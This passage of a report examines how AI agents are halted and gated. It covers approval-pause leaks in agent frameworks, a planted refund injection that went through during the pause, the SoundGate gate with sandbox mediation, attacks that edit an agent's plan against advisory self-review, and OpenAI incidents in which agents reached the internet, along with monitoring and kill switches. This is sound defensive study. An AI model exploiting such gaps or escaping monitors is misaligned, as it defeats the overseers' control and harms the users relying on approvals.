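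The "no" entries show that the failures are avoidable. Three frameworks save completed work and do not repeat it when they resume. OpenAI's SDK rejects a time limit it cannot enforce, which is inconvenient for the programmer but less misleading than reporting a timeout that stops nothing.

Khan describes the results as a mismatch between what users expect and what the frameworks do, and leaves open whether each result is a bug. No framework formally guarantees the four clauses, and LangGraph's documentation explains that a resumed step starts again from the beginning. But the same documentation describes the approval feature as a way to pause the graph's execution, which most people would take to mean that the whole graph pauses.

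Khan located the leak more precisely in a larger test of 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions in the same super-step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later super-steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent the leak by making every consequential action wait for the approval, but has to foresee which actions might otherwise run alongside the request.

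Switching to more robust software solves only part of the problem. Temporal, a system for long-running programs, records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. In Khan's tests, it did not repeat a completed action when it resumed. But a parallel action still went ahead during an approval pause, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout. Khan does not treat the parallel action as a violation of Temporal's guarantees, because the documentation doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others.

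### How often agents trigger the leak

A sibling leak can occur only if the model requests a consequential action together with another tool call. To measure how often this happens, Khan ran each model 100 times on each of ten tasks written to make it possible. GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 4%, while a DeepSeek model queried through the company's own service never did. The task mattered as much as the model, with GPT-4o combining the calls in 75% of its runs on one clean-up task.

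Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three of the tasks most likely to cause a leak. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%, the consequential action happened during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model accounted for none.

Every time a model combined the calls, the action went through. This is unsurprising because Khan had put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches, which had leaked in every earlier test. The 18% therefore mainly measures how often these four older models combine calls on tasks that encourage it. The same model output would not have caused a leak in a workflow where the action comes after the approval.

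Ordinary benchmark tasks seldom exposed the gap. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls from τ-bench, an outside benchmark of customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 71 of them, the model requested an action that would need approval, but it never combined that action with a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two of these actions together in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any, but Claude never did.

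This habit offers limited protection because it depends on the task. When Khan chose five jobs that call for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are also common in the benchmark, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential actions.

A hostile instruction can also produce the combination. Khan gave four models a support ticket containing a planted refund request. The models requested the refund alongside other calls in 121 of 400 runs, 95 of them with GPT-4o. In all 121, the refund went through while the run was waiting for approval, so the approval step gave no protection.

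Users have also reported related failures. Khan found 13 incidents in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work after a resume, and two involved runs that continued after cancellation. In the other five, the framework mishandled parallel approval requests, but none of those users reported an action that happened while they were deciding. The evidence for sibling leaks therefore comes only from Khan's experiments. An operator might not notice such a leak, or might blame the tool, so the absence of reports does not prove that leaks are rare.

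### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that has to approve every side effect. It does not repair the frameworks' scheduling. Instead, the developer puts a wrapper around each tool, and the wrapper asks SoundGate for permission immediately before the tool acts. A refund would proceed as follows:

1. The wrapper submits the refund to the gate with the name of the run and a key that identifies the action, such as "refund" plus the order number.
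2. The gate refuses the refund if a user has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same refund, or if someone has rejected it.
3. If the refund requires approval, the gate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise, it releases the refund at once.
4. The wrapper sends the money only after the gate has released the refund.

A parallel branch, a repeated step or a forgotten thread may still attempt an action, but the gate refuses or holds it. The rest of the run continues, so the agent can look up the customer's order history while the refund is on hold. The gate also holds the confirmation e-mail if the operator has marked e-mails as needing approval, but not otherwise.

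If the harness generates a new key each time it repeats a step, the gate cannot detect the repetition and may release a second payment. If two different payments share a key, the gate blocks the second one, which is a nuisance, but the operator will notice it.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate blocked no legitimate actions while agents completed τ-bench tasks, and it added about 1 millisecond to each write. It can still handle about 12,000 requests per second when it saves its decisions to disk so that they survive a crash.

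Khan also used formal verification to prove mathematically that a model of the gate's decision logic obeys stated rules for any number of runs and actions. A separate exhaustive search of a small version checked about 75 million states and found no violation.

The program that runs is separate from the model, so Khan compared them by giving both the same 12 million random operations. Their answers never differed, which is a strong test but not a proof that they always match. The verification also assumes that the operating system, the storage and the programming language's standard library work correctly. The work still uncovered two faults that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

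The guarantee holds only if every side effect passes through the gate, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool runs without permission, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

A sandbox can enforce this condition. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in an environment whose only network connection led to the gate, and an unwrapped tool that tried to contact an outside service failed with an error. Effects that need no network, such as changes to a shared file, require additional kernel restrictions, which Khan demonstrated separately. The sandbox thus blocks ways around the gate, and the gate decides which actions to allow.

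The gate then becomes a target itself, since the agent's code can send it any input. Khan tried about 180,000 malformed inputs, and none made the gate release an action. But Khan found the failures and also built the gate to fix them, so an independent attack on it would be more convincing. SoundGate cannot recall a payment it has already released, and it does not help the employee decide whether a refund is justified.

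### Warnings that halt nothing

Some agents review their own plans before acting and may correctly identify a dangerous step. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) inspected five agent designs and frameworks (Reflexion, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain) and found that the review is only advisory in all of them, so the software records the warning and continues. According to Wang, this is because developers introduced self-review to improve the quality of the work, not to stop attacks.

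Wang separates the chance that the reviewer flags a harmful step, *p*_d, from the chance that the software halts after a flag, *p*_e. The chance that a harmful step leads to a halt is *p*_d × *p*_e. If the software never halts, that chance is 0 whether the reviewer catches 90% of harmful steps or 99%.

Wang inserted harmful steps into agents' plans and varied only whether a warning ended the run, keeping the reviewer and the harmful goals the same. The attacks succeeded in 48.3% of 203 runs when warnings were advisory, compared with 10.8% of 194 runs when they were binding and ended the run. For five commercial models tested separately on 50 tasks, attack success rates fell from 26–58% with advisory warnings to 0–2% with binding ones.

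The comparison is persuasive because it isolates a single change, but Wang's theory overstates the effect. It counts every attack that the software does not halt as a success, so it predicts a 100% success rate with advisory warnings, about twice the measured rate. Some attacks evidently fail for other reasons, for example because the agent does not carry out the planted step.

The attacker in the main experiment was also unusually powerful, because it could edit the agent's plan and restore the edit whenever the agent revised it. When the hostile text arrived only through tool results, as in most prompt injection, attacks succeeded in about 2 of 110 runs with advisory warnings and 1 of 111 with binding ones, a difference too small to be meaningful.

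Binding warnings work only if the software can read them. On a larger set of 200 tasks, the success rate for Grok-4.3 fell only from 62.2% to 31.7%, because many of its warnings did not contain a clear verdict. An operator could halt the agent on every unclear verdict, but this would probably cause more false halts. Wang instead trained a separate controller, which interpreted unclear verdicts much better than fixed rules did.

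For each of the five commercial models, false halts occurred on at most 2% of 50 harmless tasks, though 50 tasks are too few to measure such a low rate well. Two language models judged whether each attack had succeeded. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, acts on its classifier's objections. But people, too, can treat a warning as advice, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

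### Who answers the alert

OpenAI changed its rules after the July incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect a problem. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

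If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to prove the alert false before letting the run continue.

The rule still depends on people following it and on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI said it was building a system to terminate evaluations automatically if paged staff did not respond within a short time. By November, one kind of alert triggered an automatic stop. If the monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job without waiting for a response, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

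Lack of a response can also block a single action without ending the run. SoundGate holds an undecided action indefinitely, which prevents harm but may leave a customer waiting. Khan therefore added a timer that rejects the action after a set period. In a test, the action stayed rejected even when an approval arrived after the deadline. This works well for a refund, but if an agent is already breaking into systems through a route the gate does not control, the whole run has to stop.

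People can take hours to stop an agent after monitors detect a problem. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. The run stopped two and a half hours after that. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the responders took about five times as long as it allows.

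### Cutting off the model

Stopping an agent can now take much less time than deciding to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system covers all research work with OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI's document *Control Room* explains that the system tracks jobs across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluations and data processing.

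The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because this software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

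The halt is independent of the program a researcher writes for a particular experiment, because researchers may forget to include a stop command or build it badly. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a faulty harness had broken the agent's own command for quitting. In any design, the switch must be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can alter or disable it may keep running after someone orders it to stop.

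Control Room also stops model output if it fails or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. Likewise, a SoundGate wrapper that cannot contact the gate has to refuse the action. A fault in either system therefore interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI accepts this for research jobs, where an interruption is expensive but rarely dangerous. The choice would be harder for an agent that hospital staff rely on.

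An agent without model output cannot choose new actions, but a command it has already started may continue. For example, a script that copies files to another server can finish without the model. Control Room's 35-second limit therefore applies only to the model and doesn't guarantee Khan's fourth clause. To meet that clause, the operator also has to shut down the sandbox or block its side effects. Even so, 35 seconds is less than 1% of the time between the start of the investigation and the halt on 20 September, so deciding sooner would help more than speeding up the switch.

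### Who may restart the run

A restart can undo the benefit of a halt if the cause is still present, as happened when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July. An authorised person should therefore decide when to restart, as in Fernandez's design for persistent halts, rather than a timer like the one that triggers Nygard's half-open state.

Someone must already have the authority to stop the agent when an incident begins. After July, OpenAI promised to define who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. It also plans to specify which teams must take part in the response, because one team may see an agent's misconduct as a security problem and another may see it as a training problem. The published plan lists these decisions but not who will make them.

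OpenAI's restarts have become more cautious. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of job separately, giving priority to safety research. As of 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause.

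OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. The requirement would still shift the burden of proof for a restart, as the 30-minute rule does for a halt.

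Whoever restarts a run also has to know which actions have already happened, or the agent may repeat them. A saved conversation is an unreliable record, because a payment may have gone through after the framework reported a timeout. SoundGate can keep its own log of released actions. When Khan killed the gate mid-session and restarted it, the gate still blocked an earlier action from being released a second time.

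### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US Congress would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it to pass before the newly elected Congress takes office in January.
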